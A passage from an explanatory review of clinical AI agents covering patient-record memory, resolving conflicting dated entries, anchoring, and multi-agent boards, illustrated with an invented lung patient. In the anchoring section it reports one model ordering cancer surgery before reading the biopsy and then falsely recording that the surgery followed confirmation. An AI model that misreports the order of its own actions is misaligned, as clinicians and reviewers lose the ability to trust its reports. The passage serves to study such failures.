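Xiang and colleagues also tried a rolling summary, which three Qwen3.5 models updated with seven days of records at a time. The summary lowered accuracy by 1.7 points overall compared with reading the full history, and by 4.8 points on questions whose evidence was spread across the pregnancy. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on questions that depended on one piece of evidence. Building the summary took about 62,000 tokens per question, twice as many as reading the full history once, though a clinic could reuse a summary for several questions. An agent that searched the original records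 for each question did best, scoring 4.6 points higher than reading the full history.

Yang and colleagues tested the page index on 300 questions about 100 MIMIC-IV patients. For questions that covered several hospital stays, the agent using the index found 84.6% of the necessary documents, compared with 70.1% for retrieval that could filter by stay. Filtered retrieval found more when the question was about a single stay.

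Across all questions, the stays the agent selected contained 97.7% of the necessary documents, but it opened only 87.7%, so it was better at choosing the right stay than at choosing documents from their one-line descriptions. The comparison probably favors the index, because the model that drafted the questions could see the index. The researchers also warn that descriptions can be inaccurate, or become outdated if an update fails.

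Traj-CoA's results hint that repeated summarizing may reduce accuracy. The system was tested on 300 patients, 28 of whom were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Its AUC for separating patients with cancer from those without was 0.766 with the event list and 0.748 without it, but repeated runs varied by about 0.02, so the list's benefit may be chance. With the total input held at 80,000 tokens, the AUC was 0.765 with ten blocks and 0.724 with forty. The system rewrites the summary once more for each additional block, but with only 28 cancers this difference is also uncertain.

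The developers reviewed three cancers the system missed and found that it relied too heavily on recent, reassuring scans. One patient had a small nodule on a scan three years earlier. Later scans showed no new suspicious nodules, and the system rated the risk at 4 out of 10. Keeping an old finding in the history does not ensure that the final agent gives it enough weight.

Wearable devices make storage even harder because they can add new values every day. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates one to five years of device readings, examinations and life events for 100 fictional people. Agents that queried these data in a database scored 48% to 58%, while systems that retrieved passages from a memory scored 30% to 38%. The gap was widest on questions that compared periods or asked why a value had changed.

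Models can also lose track of earlier details within a single long conversation. *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 400 simulated medical conversations averaging 22 rounds each, and the best model scored 59.75%. The test also covers safety and resistance to distracting information, so the score doesn't measure memory alone.

### When an agent's summary enters the record

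An agent may save its summary as a note in the chart, where the next agent will read it as evidence. Suppose it saves "blood thinner stopped", and a doctor copies the line into the note for the next visit. A later search then returns gastroenterology's note, the agent's summary and the doctor's copy. The three documents appear to agree, but they all record the same decision, which cardiology has since reversed.

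ClinTraceBench, MedLoCoMo and ObGynLongBench do not save a model's answers and give them back to it at a later visit, so they can't measure how often such errors spread. However, Xiang and colleagues found that errors cluster by patient. Among 240 patients with two successive decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61.4% of the second questions right when it had answered the first correctly, compared with 48.8% when it had been wrong. The two figures were almost the same for Gemini 3 Flash.

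The models never saw their earlier answers, so the first mistake could not have caused the second. More likely, some records are harder for a model to interpret. If so, an agent is more likely to save an error when working from one of these records, and the same difficulty makes it less likely to notice the error next time.

Software can limit the damage by labeling every note an agent wrote and excluding those notes when it counts evidence. The agent can still use them to find the original documents. If a clinician copies a line from such a note, the copied line should keep the label.

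### A 60-word summary of the invented patient

Suppose the agent wrote this summary after the January 2026 scan, shortly before cardiology's letter arrived:

> The lung nodule under follow-up is now 10 mm, slightly larger than on the previous CT. Kidney function has declined; eGFR was 27 in January 2026. Cardiology started a blood thinner, but gastroenterology stopped it after a gastrointestinal bleed. The patient has no new breathing problems and has not lost weight. The lung clinic will decide on a contrast CT and biopsy.

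Every sentence was correct on the day the agent wrote it, yet the summary can no longer answer two of the clinic's three questions.

**Has the nodule grown?** The 8 mm and 9 mm measurements and their dates were left out when the summary was written. "Slightly larger" is true of the last six months, but a reader can't tell that the nodule grew 2 mm in a year or calculate its doubling time.

The summary still gives the latest eGFR with its date, which the clinic needs to weigh the risk of contrast dye. At a later visit, the clinic can see from the date that the result is old and that it should look for a newer one.

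The summary suggests that the patient is not taking a blood thinner. Once cardiology restarts the drug, the summary is wrong, but nothing in its text shows this. This error is more dangerous than the missing measurements because the summary seems to answer whether the biopsy can go ahead.

A safer memory stores each fact as a separate entry with its source, date, status and author. After the agent has read cardiology's letter, the entries could look like this:

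| Fact | Source | Date | Status | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule 8 mm | CT report | January 2025 | Earlier value, needed for growth | Radiologist |
| Nodule 9 mm | CT report, other hospital | July 2025 | Earlier value, identity confirmed | Radiologist |
| Nodule 10 mm | CT report | January 2026 | Latest value | Radiologist |
| eGFR 61 | Laboratory result | January 2025 | Earlier value | Laboratory |
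| eGFR 27 | Laboratory result | January 2026 | Latest value | Laboratory |
| Blood thinner stopped after bleed | Gastroenterology note | 2025 | Drug since restarted; bleed still relevant | Gastroenterologist |
| Blood thinner restarted | Cardiology letter | January 2026 | Current, missing from medication list | Cardiologist |

The source should be a link to the exact document, so that the agent or a clinician can read the original wording. The date should be the day of the test or decision, because using the day the agent saved the entry would make an old result look new. If the entry is the agent's own conclusion, such as the doubling time, it should name the agent as its author and link to the measurements the agent used.

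The status is the field most likely to become outdated, and a label alone isn't enough to choose between conflicting entries. The search by date that finds cardiology's restart letter can also catch many outdated entries if software repeats it whenever the agent is about to rely on an entry.

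## Deciding which recorded facts still hold

The agent has found every document about the lung patient's blood thinner, but the documents conflict. The medication list gives a stop date, while a cardiology letter describes a restart. The simplest rule would be to believe the newest entry, which would prevent a common mistake. *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of giving a model a patient's history, and outdated evidence was the largest source of error in seven of them. When asked for one patient's most recent clotting time, three systems gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. The latest result was 38.6 seconds. The earlier value would suggest a strong effect from a blood thinner, while the latest is close to normal.

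For a repeated laboratory test, the rule works well if "newest" refers to the day of the blood sample. Elsewhere it often fails. Here are five ways it could mislead the lung clinic, all invented:

| Newest entry | What the rule concludes | What the agent should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The January 2025 eGFR of 61, uploaded by another hospital in February 2026 | eGFR is 61 | The latest measurement is still 27 |
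| A new medication list that doesn't mention a blood thinner | No blood thinner | The list may be incomplete |
| "Anticoagulant stopped", copied into a note after the restart | Not taking it | The note repeats an old decision |
| "Lung cancer" in a referral letter, with no biopsy | Cancer | Cancer is only suspected |
| "No history of bleeding" in an AI scribe's note | No earlier bleed | The gastroenterology note is more reliable |

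### The date of the event and the date of the note

Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, give each piece of evidence four dates: when the event happened, when someone documented it, when the software received the document, and when the system first took it into account. They work for a company that builds patient-record software, and their paper presents a design without test results, but the distinction is still useful. Suppose cardiology restarted a patient's blood thinner on January 8, but the letter reached the record on January 20. The patient was supposed to be taking the drug on January 15, but anyone reviewing whether the lung clinic made a reasonable decision that day needs to know that the letter had not yet arrived.

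Event dates also show whether two entries conflict. *TOKI* (2026), a method for resolving contradictions in agent memory, treats two facts as contradictory only if they give different values for the same thing at the same time. If one fact holds from *a* until *b* and the other from *c* until *d*, their periods overlap when *a* < *d* and *c* < *b*. "Not taking a blood thinner" held from the bleed in June 2025 until January 8, 2026, and "prescribed a blood thinner" has held since then. The periods don't overlap, so both statements are true. The medication list does conflict with the current prescription, because its "stopped" entry has no end date and so still seems to apply.

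Even with the right dates, the agent has to understand what changed. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* that a new drug may add to a treatment rather than replace it. If cardiology prescribes a blood pressure drug in February, the January decision about the blood thinner still holds.

### Missing, planned and suspected

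A stop date records a decision to end a drug, but a drug may be missing from a medication list because nobody prescribed it, another hospital did, or nobody updated the list. The instructions for an intensive care agent in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) therefore require an explicit "stopped" entry when something ends. They also tell the agent not to treat missing urine measurements as a sign that the patient has stopped producing urine.

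How quickly an entry becomes less reliable depends on what it records. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) presents an agent that gives less weight to a two-year-old medication list than to a recent one, but gives a recorded allergy full weight however old the entry is. If a newer document doesn't mention the allergy, that is no reason to drop the allergy.

The agent also needs to preserve how certain the original wording was. The software in *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) labels each statement in the notes as past, active or planned before comparing the notes with a hospital's tables. "Restart Eliquis if the endoscopy is clear" would be a plan, so the agent would have to look for the endoscopy result before reporting a restart.

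The agent should also check whether the record supports a diagnosis. The lung patient's eGFR of 27 is low enough to affect today's contrast decision. But doctors normally diagnose chronic kidney disease only after kidney function has been abnormal for at least three months, and this patient has had only one abnormal result. If a note calls the disease chronic, the agent should report chronic kidney disease as suspected until a second test confirms it.

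Agents can also act before a diagnosis is confirmed. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage simulated cases built from real hospital records. In one case, GPT-5.6-Terra ordered breast cancer surgery before it opened the biopsy result. It then read the result, which confirmed cancer, and incorrectly wrote that the surgery had followed the confirmation. A reviewer would have needed the log of tool calls to notice the error.

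### Copied text and false statements

Contradictory records are common even without AI. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one US health system. Half of the words (50.1%) repeated earlier text about the same patient, and that share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Clinicians have good reasons to copy text, since important facts would otherwise get lost among hundreds of older notes. But a copied mistake can become almost impossible to correct, because nobody can find and mark every copy.

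Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied text in 173 notes by trainee doctors in one intensive care unit against orders, drug charts and other original sources. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| The note left out something that had been done or ordered | 320 |
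| The note said something different from the source | 143 |
| The statement was no longer true | 58 |

One note still included the phrase "stopping dobutamine" after doctors had restarted that heart drug, the same mistake as in the lung patient's medication list. On average, each note contained just over one wrong or outdated statement. A single reviewer checked the notes and looked only at copied text, so the study can't show whether typed text is more accurate. An agent that summarized these notes faithfully would still repeat their errors.

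Repeated text in a patient's record can look like independent evidence, as can an agent's summary that a doctor has copied into the chart. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on analyzing the language of intensive care notes, recommends giving heavily copied notes less weight or declining to draw a conclusion from them.

A later entry may also be less accurate than an earlier one. In the AI scribe study described earlier, Fox and colleagues found a note that gave a patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as exactly 7.0%, when the patient had recalled about 7.7%. An older laboratory report would be better evidence of that result than either the note or the patient's memory.

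Models often accept false statements in notes. Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which researchers added one made-up recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted false information more often from discharge notes than from social media posts. The press release mentions nine models, while Reuters mentions 20.

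In an earlier study, which Mount Sinai summarized in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, researchers put one invented medical term into each fictional case. Models often confidently explained the nonexistent condition, but did so much less after the researchers added a one-line warning to the prompt.

A warning is less likely to help with a false statement about the patient than with bad medical advice. A model can recognize bad advice about milk from its medical knowledge, but it can find out whether this patient stopped a drug in June only by checking another document or asking someone.

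### A procedure for settling conflicts

An agent can handle most of these cases by working through six steps:

1. Store each claim as a separate entry, as in the safer memory described earlier, and add the date of the document. Label the claim as past, current, planned or suspected. If the event date is missing, leave it blank instead of using the date of the note.

2. Trace copied statements to the earliest version and count them once. When two claims conflict, keep both, as the rules for removing duplicates in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) require.

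3. Put the claims in order of event date and check whether their periods overlap. If they don't, keep the older claim as history.

4. If they do overlap, prefer the source with direct knowledge. For a cancer diagnosis, that is usually the pathology report. For a decision to restart a drug, it is the doctor who made it, and for whether the patient swallows the tablets, it is the patient.

5. Let a later claim replace an earlier one only if it reports a change or corrects a mistake. "Restarted on January 8" does so, but a list that omits the drug does not.

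6. If the conflict remains and the answer could change treatment, show both claims and ask a person who can settle it.

Software can compare the dates, but recognizing that one statement replaces another is still difficult. Haghifam and colleagues built a memory system that searches for older facts affected by each new entry and moves the replaced ones to a separate history. On invented healthcare conversations, it found 53.9% of the pairs in which a newer fact replaced an older one, compared with 28.6% for a simpler method. The researchers used a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to update the memory, and a larger one might do better.

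The memory made little difference when a stronger model could read much of the original record. GPT-5 correctly answered 68% of questions about updated facts with the memory and 66% with as much of the record as would fit. For a patient with a short history, like the lung patient, rereading the dated documents may work just as well.

### Anchoring on an early interpretation

Anchoring means giving an early interpretation too much weight after the evidence has changed. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied it in 94 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. The study divided each stay into 30-minute windows and, for each window tested, showed the agent only what was known by then. The agent had to judge whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, list the acute problems, and recommend up to five actions.

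At least two of five senior intensive care physicians reviewed each of 930 windows, knowing how the rest of the stay had gone, and decided which actions would have helped that patient and which would have been dangerous. The researchers used these judgments as the correct answers, rather than the original doctors' actions. The physicians judged 5.2% of 2,196 actions in the records to be potentially harmful, so an agent that copied the original doctors perfectly would have copied some mistakes.

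This hindsight also makes the test harder than bedside work. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' judgments of the patient's condition almost perfectly when it could see the whole stay, but the best agent using the same model was right in only 46% of windows. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to poor reasoning over time. But part of it must come from not knowing the future, and the study did not measure how well physicians would do without hindsight.

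The researchers also built an agent called ICU-Evo, which stores recent readings, trends, important events, summaries and its own hypotheses about the patient. They compared it with a system that retrieved five earlier windows:

| Model | At least one right action: retrieval | ICU-Evo | Harmful recommendations: retrieval | ICU-Evo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.0% | 67.6% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
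| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6% | 67.6% | 21.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.3% | 52.6% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

With all three models, ICU-Evo recommended more of the right actions and more harmful ones. Shen and colleagues explain that agents tend to recognize part of a familiar syndrome and recommend the full treatment before ruling out reasons against it. Of 394 harmful recommendations by GPT-5.4, 54 concerned blood thinners.

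The size of the increase is doubtful. In the paper's breakdown by disease, which covers 82% of the stays, between 10% and 18% of GPT-5.4's recommendations with ICU-Evo were harmful in each disease group. Even if every recommendation in the remaining stays had been harmful, the overall share would have been at most about 30%, not the reported 47.3%. On a larger set of windows labeled by a model, ICU-Evo raised the share of harmful recommendations with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B but slightly lowered it with GPT-5.4, from 9.6% to 9.0%.

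One case shows how an old interpretation can lead to a dangerous recommendation. A woman with bleeding around the brain had repeated rises in pressure inside the skull. ICU-Evo stored a note that she needed "aggressive, anticipatory" treatment, including drugs that draw water out of the brain. By the eighth day, her blood sodium was so high that the physicians considered further routine doses dangerous, but the agent still recommended them. Its record of trends contained no sodium values to check the note against.

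The researchers' main example of anchoring is less clear. A heart defect kept a patient's oxygen saturation at 85% to 93%. The agent had stored a hypothesis from an earlier crisis that the low oxygen was resistant to treatment. When the patient was stable, the agent still recommended oxygen to reach 88% to 92%, although the physicians had advised giving it only if saturation fell below 85% or the patient had symptoms. However, the dangerous action the physicians had listed was aiming above 95%, which the agent did not propose.

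Removing the stored hypotheses raised the share of windows with at least one right action from 52.6% to 60.1% with Qwen3-235B but lowered it from 67.6% to 55.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stored interpretations can evidently either help or mislead an agent. A developer could have the agent check each interpretation against the newest results before using it, and record what would make it wrong.

Somewhat newer models also have trouble acting on new evidence. Ding and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, at 240 decision points in 40 patients' histories. The median F1 score, which penalizes both missed and incorrect items, was 48% for identifying relevant evidence, 18% for describing the patient's current state and 12% for choosing the next actions. Even when the models identified the evidence, they failed to make the linked update in 74% to 91% of cases.

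The scores are low partly because the test is hard. Three physicians completed 50 of the decision points with the same information and scored about 13 points higher than the average model on the patient's state and 19 points higher on actions. If those decision points were typical, the physicians scored only about 30% on the patient's state. The gap between physicians and models is therefore more informative than the models' scores alone.

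### A cough that began before the drug

A short test by the physician Peter Farag requires little more than putting two events in order. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes its single case. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain starts coughing. Later, at a routine checkup, she forgets to mention the cough and leaves with a prescription for enalapril, a blood pressure drug. The model must find what triggered the cough, asking questions until it is confident.

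The patient's cough began before the first dose of enalapril, a drug well known for causing a dry cough. In September 2025, all eight models tested blamed enalapril, and none asked a question first. Farag repeated the test with 13 models in March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was always correct, Grok 4.20 was sometimes correct, and the other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed every time.

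Grok has several internal agents debate a question before it answers. In 40 runs, it never succeeded when the debate lasted less than 25 seconds and nearly always did when it lasted more than 33. Farag thinks this is because longer debates were more likely to include an agent that checked the timeline.

This was an informal test with one case, so it can't show how often models make such mistakes in practice. The models are also older than the best ones of December 2026. The expected answer, acid reflux without heartburn, is debatable because the description doesn't contain enough information to confirm it. Asking about other symptoms would have been a good response, but blaming enalapril for starting the cough was clearly wrong.

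Simple software could catch this error if the dates are in the record. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes automatic checks for events in the wrong order and for conditions that can't both be true at once. A similar check could reject any claim that a drug caused a symptom that began before the first dose, but it would have to allow for a drug making an existing symptom worse.

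### The three blood thinner entries

With dates added, the invented patient's record contains these entries:

| Entry | Event date | Reached the record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban (Eliquis) started | January 22, 2025 | January 22, 2025 | Cardiology prescription |
| "Anticoagulant stopped after GI bleed" | June 18, 2025 | June 18, 2025 | Gastroenterology note; stop date also on the medication list |
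| "Eliquis resumed" | January 8, 2026 | January 20, 2026 | Cardiology letter |

The first two entries describe past events, though the bleed still matters for the biopsy. The third records a later change and comes from cardiology, which made the decision. The agent can therefore conclude that cardiology restarted apixaban on January 8 and the medication list is out of date.

It can't conclude that the patient is taking the drug today. The patient may never have collected the tablets, or may have stopped again without telling anyone. The letter also doesn't give the dose or the time of the last tablet, which the clinic needs to plan the biopsy. If the clinic asks, "Did cardiology restart the blood thinner?", the agent can answer yes and cite the letter. If it asks, "Is the patient taking it now?", the agent should reply:

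> Cardiology restarted apixaban on January 8, but the medication list still shows it as stopped in June 2025. Please ask the patient whether they are taking it, at what dose, and when they last took it. Until you have confirmed this, plan the biopsy as if the patient is taking it.

Suppose a lung clinic note from January 22 also said "anticoagulant stopped after GI bleed". The identical wording would suggest that it was copied from the June note, so the agent's answer would stay the same. But if the note said "patient reports taking no blood thinner since June", it would be new evidence from the patient, who knows best what they are taking. The agent should then alert cardiology as well, because a patient who needs a blood thinner and isn't taking it may be at risk of a stroke.

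In this case, a nurse calls the patient, who has been taking apixaban twice a day since January 8 and took a tablet that morning.

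## Combining the work of several specialties

The agent now has the facts it needs for the lung clinic. The nodule has grown from 8 to 10 mm in a year (radiology), the latest eGFR is 27 (laboratory), and the patient is taking apixaban (cardiology). The clinic needs one plan that takes account of all three.

### What crosses specialty lines

A finding in one specialty can change what is safe in another. The eGFR matters for the contrast dye and apixaban matters for the biopsy, but the eGFR also matters for the biopsy because the kidneys remove about a quarter of the apixaban in the body. When they work poorly, the drug can act for longer, and this patient may have to stop it earlier before a biopsy. An agent could answer the contrast and biopsy questions correctly and still miss this link.

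Specialists also use different words for the same thing. The laboratory prints "eGFR 27", a kidney specialist may write "G4", and a surgeon may write "renal impairment". One word can have two meanings. An oncologist calls a tumor "secondary" when it has spread from elsewhere, while an endocrinologist calls a gland's failure "secondary" when another gland no longer stimulates it.

An agent can also mistake a real conflict for a difference in wording. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes three specialist agents that chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The agent that combined their answers treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

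A CT scan shows the whole nodule and its surroundings, while a pathology slide shows the cells in the small piece that a biopsy needle removed. If the slide looks harmless but the nodule keeps growing, the needle may have missed it. Noticing this requires comparing the radiology and pathology results.

### Three designs, step by step

In the simplest design, one agent has all the tools. In the *PhysicianBench* benchmark, for example, the agent receives a task and 14 tools for searching the patient's record, placing orders and saving a document. It calls a tool, adds the reply to its history and chooses the next call, for up to 100 rounds. Everything it has read stays in that history, although the software cuts off any reply longer than 10,000 characters and prompts the agent to narrow its search.

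An orchestrator divides the work among other agents and combines their results. *Cerebra* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for assessing dementia. A clinician asks, for example, how likely a patient is to develop dementia within three years, and one agent selects the period and the available data. The system divides the analysis by type of data rather than by medical specialty, with separate agents for the coded record, the clinical notes and the images. Each returns a probability with supporting evidence. A summary agent then runs a discussion in which the agents propose and criticize conclusions, and the system produces one risk estimate.

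In a board, several agents discuss the same case. MedAgents, one of the six designs that Zhu and colleagues tested, chooses specialist roles to suit the question. Each specialist agent analyzes the case, another agent combines their views into a report, and the specialists review it. They repeat this until they agree or reach a limit, then a final agent gives the answer. ReConcile, another of the six, has no central agent. Its members read each other's explanations, revise their answers and vote, and more confident votes count for more.

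Each hand-over can lose something different:

| Hand-over | What can disappear | Example from the lung patient |
|---|---|---|
| Tool to agent | Results beyond a length limit | The last cardiology letter |
| Orchestrator to specialist | Facts outside the specialist's task | The imaging agent gets the scans but not the eGFR |
| Specialist to orchestrator | Dates, sources and doubts | "eGFR 27, January 2026, one result" becomes "reduced kidney function" |
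| One board round to the next | The link between a claim and its source | "No blood thinner" no longer mentions the outdated medication list |
| Board to clinician | Minority views | The cardiology agent's objection is missing from the recommendation |

### Splitting up a mixed workload

Klang and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work prevents the single agent's decline described earlier. They gave a single agent and an orchestrator batches of unrelated tasks: finding research abstracts, copying details from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. The single agent received the whole batch, while the orchestrator gave each task to a separate worker with one tool.

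| Tasks in the batch | Single agent | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.1% correct | 90.6% correct |
| 80 | 16.6% correct | 65.3% correct |

These figures combine four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B. With GPT-4.1-mini, the best of them, both designs scored 96% on five tasks. At 80 tasks, the orchestrator scored 91.4% and the single agent scored 33.9%. The single agent used 3.9 million tokens for the largest batches, compared with 60,000 for the orchestrator. The orchestrator took about three times as long as the single agent with five tasks, but little more than a third as long with 80.

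The single agent's decline was partly due to technical failures, as several large batches with Llama 2 and Qwen3 returned no usable answer. All four models are much less capable than those of December 2026, which might handle larger batches.

The experiment measures how well a system handles a mixed workload. It doesn't test clinical disagreement, because each task had one correct answer and no worker needed another's result. The orchestrator only had to send out the tasks and collect the replies. Klang and colleagues note that they did not test clinical decision-making.

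A hospital could reasonably use an orchestrator to check drug doses for 80 patients. The lung clinic, however, has three questions about one patient, and the answers depend on each other. If separate workers review the patient's kidney function and blood thinner, the orchestrator has to recognize that poor kidney function may prolong the effect of apixaban. This experiment did not require it to make that kind of connection.

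### Tumor board cases that unfold over time

*MTBBench* (2025) tests single agents on cases like those at a molecular tumor board, where specialists also consider genetic changes in the cancer. One part has 390 questions about 26 patients with head and neck cancer. The agent first examines images of stained tissue, then blood tests from before surgery. After receiving the surgery report, it has to predict whether the patient will survive five years and whether the cancer will return within two. The other part has 183 questions about 40 cancer patients, whose timelines and genetic results arrive in stages.

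| Type of question | Best score without specialist tools | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 63.2% | GPT-4o |
| Blood tests | 82.8% | Llama 90B |
| Survival and recurrence after surgery | 65.6% | InternVL3-78B |
| Outcome, from the timeline | 83.0% | Qwen3 32B |
| Progression, from the timeline | 68.2% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Recurrence, from the timeline | 56.7% | Llama 3.3 70B |

The scores are uncertain by about 6 to 14 points either way. Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no question about recurrence. A low score on that question doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning, because nobody can predict recurrence reliably from such data. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

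Specialist tools helped some models with the tissue images, raising their scores by up to nine points. One tool picks the description that best matches a slide, and another estimates the share of cells that a stain has marked. A hospital can therefore add some specialist skill to a single agent without adding a second agent.

The benchmark closes all files after each question. The agent keeps its earlier reasoning and a list of the files it has opened, but it has to request a file again to see the contents. Until it does, it relies on its own earlier reasoning, as a clinician relies on a colleague's hand-over notes.

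In one case, Gemma 3 27B answered a question about whether a patient's pancreatic cancer would return. When it was then asked whether the cancer would progress, it reused that analysis without reopening the files and wrongly answered yes. Qwen3 32B requested the timeline and the tissue report again and answered correctly. One case can't show how often this happens, but an agent should reopen the source whenever a new question depends on it.

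### A diagnosis found and then overridden

PhysicianBench contains 100 tasks across 21 specialties, adapted from real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for written advice. GPT-5.5 had the top score, 46%, but completed only 28% of the tasks on all three of its attempts.

On average, 50% of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning and 12% concerned finding data, although these shares partly depend on how many checks of each kind the benchmark contains.

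In the case of a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, an agent found the right fact but then lost it. Adrenal insufficiency means that the adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. In the primary form, called Addison's disease, the glands themselves are damaged. In the secondary form, they lack the signal from the pituitary gland but still make aldosterone, a hormone that controls the body's salt balance.

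According to an endocrinology note, the patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency caused by steroid eye drops and opioids, which an endocrinologist might not have prescribed. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved this note and called it "very informative", but then wrote in its plan that she most likely had Addison's disease, which is the primary form. It recommended starting fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. She didn't need the drug, and it can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and cause fluid overload. Her blood pressure had already reached 164/86.

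The agent based its diagnosis of Addison's disease mainly on the patient's high level of renin, a kidney enzyme. But it had also retrieved evidence against that diagnosis. Her medication list included valsartan, a blood pressure drug that commonly raises renin, and her aldosterone, which is usually low in Addison's disease, was 37 ng/dL.

An agent should be able to question a recorded diagnosis, since records contain mistakes. Here it should have reported that the diagnosis in the note was "secondary" and explained why it doubted this. It requested tests to confirm Addison's disease, but should have waited for the results before recommending starting the drug. A rule could catch this kind of error by requiring the agent to quote any recorded diagnosis it rejects and to get a clinician's approval before changing treatment.

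This agent worked alone, so the error did not come from a hand-over between agents. A second agent might have caught it by reading the original note, but probably not by reading only the finished plan, which gave supporting evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

### What improved in the stroke and dementia studies

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-agent system for acute stroke. One agent summarizes the case, another reasons through four steps based on guidelines, and a third chooses among a clot-dissolving drug, removal of the clot through a catheter, standard treatment, and a different diagnosis. The agents work in sequence rather than debating as representatives of different specialties.

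Compared with the same models working alone, the system reduced the average share of cases with invented content from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an important omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, correct treatment recommendations rose from 68.5% to 83.0% across the hospital cases and published case reports. Roughly a quarter of cases still had an important omission, which in an emergency could be that the patient takes a blood thinner that makes the clot-dissolving drug dangerous.

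Yan and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed to accuracy. For treatment decisions, the short guideline steps added 6.3 points, the fixed options added 3.8, and the summary added 0.6. For identifying the cause of the stroke, the summary added 4.1 points, but the fixed options lowered accuracy by 5.1. Most of the gain in treatment accuracy therefore seems to come from guidelines and a clear answer format, which a single agent could also use. The fixed options may also have given the system an advantage in the comparison, because the models working alone answered in free text that another program had to interpret.

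In a separate test with 161 patients, doctors made the correct treatment decision in 73.1% of cases without the system's advice and 88.6% with it. Less experienced doctors and nonspecialists benefited most. All the doctors worked from written cases, so the test didn't measure how the system would perform during an emergency.

Cerebra gives better evidence for combining different kinds of data. Its AUC for predicting dementia within three years at NYU Langone was 0.801, compared with 0.735 for its best agent using a single type of data. The gain was smaller for predictions one year ahead (0.751 compared with 0.719). At one year, the combined system also scored slightly lower than the best single data type (0.087 compared with 0.095) on a measure that gives more weight to finding the few patients who develop dementia.

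Cerebra did better than GPT-4o and GPT-5, but its agents train prediction models on thousands of patients. The language models had only the current patient's data in a prompt. In a reader study, Cerebra raised doctors' accuracy in estimating dementia risk by 17.5 points. These results support combining notes, records and images, but they don't necessarily show that several agents are needed, because a single agent could call the same prediction models as tools. Estimating one risk is also simpler than deciding what to do when two treatments conflict.

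### How boards lose evidence and minority views

Zhu and colleagues examined the discussions between agents in six team designs. They ran each design with several models on exam questions, research abstracts and medical images, for a total of 14,400 cases. Their auditing system, MedAgentAudit, used Gemini 3 Flash to read the discussions and flag ten kinds of failure. Medical experts checked 20 flagged cases of each kind.

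| Failure | Share of cases flagged | Flags the experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats its first view without checking the evidence again | 98.4% | 17 of 20 |
| The final answer relies on an agent's title instead of the evidence | 28.8% | 13 of 20 |
| An agent reports something the case does not contain | 16.6% | 13 of 20 |
| Agents leave incompatible claims unresolved | 9.3% | 14 of 20 |
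| A wrong majority overrules a correct minority | 5.1% | 14 of 20 |

The auditor was too strict, so some of these rates are probably too high. If the experts' sample is typical, for example, reliance on titles affected about 19% of cases. The rate for overruled minorities is easy to underestimate because it covers all cases, including those with no correct minority. The rate must be higher among cases that had one.

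In one brain scan case, a radiology agent correctly recognized enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Two other agents considered them normal, and the final answer followed the majority. In a pelvic CT case, the agent that combined the answers sided with the radiology agent over two others because of the radiology agent's title. Neither counting votes nor trusting the specialist is a safe rule, so the combining agent has to look at the scan again or ask someone who can.

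Evidence can also change as agents repeat it. In a pathology case, one agent initially chose the correct answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The others built on this description, and the board unanimously chose the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues found that many serious errors arose at such hand-overs between agents, when they began responding to the discussion instead of the original case.

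Reliance on titles rose from 35% the first time an agent combined the views to 69% the third time. Longer discussion may not have caused all of this increase. A board usually continues only when its members disagree, so the later rounds contain the harder cases.

Calling an agent a specialist doesn't guarantee that it has specialist knowledge. For a slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents set up agents for radiology, internal medicine and surgery, but none for pathology. Every agent in a team also used the same underlying model, so they were likely to miss the same things.

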